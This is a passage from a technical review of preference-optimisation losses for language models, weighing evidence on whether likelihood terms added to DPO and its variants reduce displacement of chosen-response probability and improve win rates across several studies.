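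In the token-level analysis, a few tokens account for most of the displacement. On Llama, most tokens' log-ratios stayed within 2.5 nats of zero after DPO, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. A rough calculation from the appendix for the other two models suggests that about two thirds of the net fall came from 4.9% of the tokens on Mistral and 1.8% on OLMo.

Many of these tokens carry little meaning by themselves. On Mistral, over half were word fragments, and the most frequent were full stops, line breaks and "the". The paper gives this concentration as the reason answers can improve while the chosen responses lose probability. But the categories don't show whether the meaning changed, since a "not" counts as one small token and losing it would reverse the medical advice.

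The paper also argues that the regulariser acts mainly on improbable tokens, because each token's gradient contains a factor of one over its probability. Most of that factor cancels, because the gradient of a probability shrinks along with the probability. The push on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with probability 0.001 gets about ten times the push of a token with probability 0.9, rather than the 900 times that the factor alone would give.

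The appendix also complicates the claim that the regulariser reduces displacement. The average token log-ratio was lower after N-DPO than after DPO on both Mistral (−0.48 against −0.30) and OLMo (−0.38 against −0.16). One likely reason is that N-DPO used about three times DPO's learning rate on all three models, and so moved further from the reference. On each model, the searches selected the highest learning rate in the range for N-DPO and the lowest $\beta$ in the range for DPO, so neither search clearly found the best setting.

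### Taking the likelihood term away

Afanasyev and Iov removed the SFT term from SLIME and changed nothing else. On Gemma3-4B, the MT-Bench score dropped from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. This is fairly direct evidence that the term improves answers within SLIME. For a rough idea of the noise, raising or lowering one of SLIME's exponents by 0.5 changed the score by about half as much.

But the experiment used one seed and did not retune the reduced loss. Without the SFT term, nothing directly raises the chosen response's probability once SLIME's margin term switches off, so the model may have done worse because it received less training. Afanasyev and Iov report no chosen log-probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the SFT term helped by preventing displacement.

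On chat data, constrained losses often did worse than DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with a range of losses. On Llama, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 9.37%, compared with 5.43% for ORPO, 5.20% for SLiC-HF and 4.25% for CPO. Those three alternatives all include supervised training on the chosen response, and they also trailed DPO on Mistral. ORPO and CPO had both beaten DPO on Li's mathematics problems. The reshaped losses IPO and SimPO also trailed DPO on Llama, at 5.89% and 6.77%, so the constraint is not the only possible cause of the lower win rates.

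The paper's own method, MixDPO, uses DPO on pairs with a clear difference in rating and SFT on the chosen responses of the pairs with the closest ratings. It reached 14.42% on Llama when SFT covered about 6,000 pairs, but 6.48% with about 19,000 and 3.80% with about 31,000. A likelihood objective may therefore help on ambiguous pairs but hurt when it replaces too many useful comparisons.

One of its tests separates these effects better than the comparison of whole losses. Three models went through the same DPO stage on the clear pairs. The first then continued with DPO on the ambiguous pairs, the second stopped, and the third trained with SFT on the chosen responses from those pairs. The third had the best length-controlled win rate. This supports using likelihood training on ambiguous pairs as a replacement for the preference loss rather than as a constraint on it.

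### What the comparisons hold fixed

The table summarises the five comparisons.

| Study | Models and data | Tuning | Seeds or runs | Chosen log-probability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | Default settings | Five seeds, possibly not independent | Not reported | DPOP +3.9 points over DPO, IPO +2.6, SimPO −11.5 |
| *Rethinking DPO* | Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 7B, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract | Two learning rates, with a coefficient sweep for BDPO only | One run | Rose under BDPO, DPOP and DPO+NLL, but in separate runs | BDPO best by less than 1 point |
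| *Normalized Rewards* | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, UltraFeedback | Search for four losses, no ranges for SFT term or DPOP | Not stated | Held by N-DPO on Llama, average token log-ratio below DPO's on Mistral and OLMo | N-DPO +0.9 to +3.3 points over DPO |
| Afanasyev and Iov | Gemma3-4B, UltraFeedback | Fixed settings | One seed | Not reported | MT-Bench −0.94 without SFT term |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Varies by method | One score per method | Not given with the scores | ORPO, CPO and SLiC-HF below DPO |

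Two other studies measured chosen log-probabilities carefully, but neither fully compared reshaped losses with constrained ones. Pipano and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities for every training pair, but compared SquaredPO only with DPO and χPO, which have no added constraint. Mouiche and Bahi measured them for both gated DPO and Cal-DPO, but compared answer quality only between gated and ungated models.

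No study here fully separates the effect of a constraint from tuning and the effective learning rate. *Normalized Rewards* comes closest, by comparing SimPO with N-SimPO on Mistral. Both used the same $\beta$ and learning rate, and they differed only in the regulariser and a slightly larger target margin for N-SimPO. N-SimPO, the constrained version, showed slightly less displacement, with an average token log-ratio of −0.81 compared with −0.93 for SimPO, but the win rate and other test scores hardly changed.

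The same paper tested N-DPO with $\lambda$ set to zero, which keeps the length normalisation but removes the regulariser. The regulariser raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. But the N-DPO scores in that test differ from those in the main results by up to 4.4 points, and the paper doesn't give the chosen log-probabilities for the runs without the regulariser.

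Using the same learning rate for every loss would not by itself make the comparison fair. A model with an SFT term keeps learning from pairs that have almost stopped affecting the DPO model, so it could score higher because it trained more, or lower because it overfitted. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to tune both losses equally and compare models at the same distance from the reference model.
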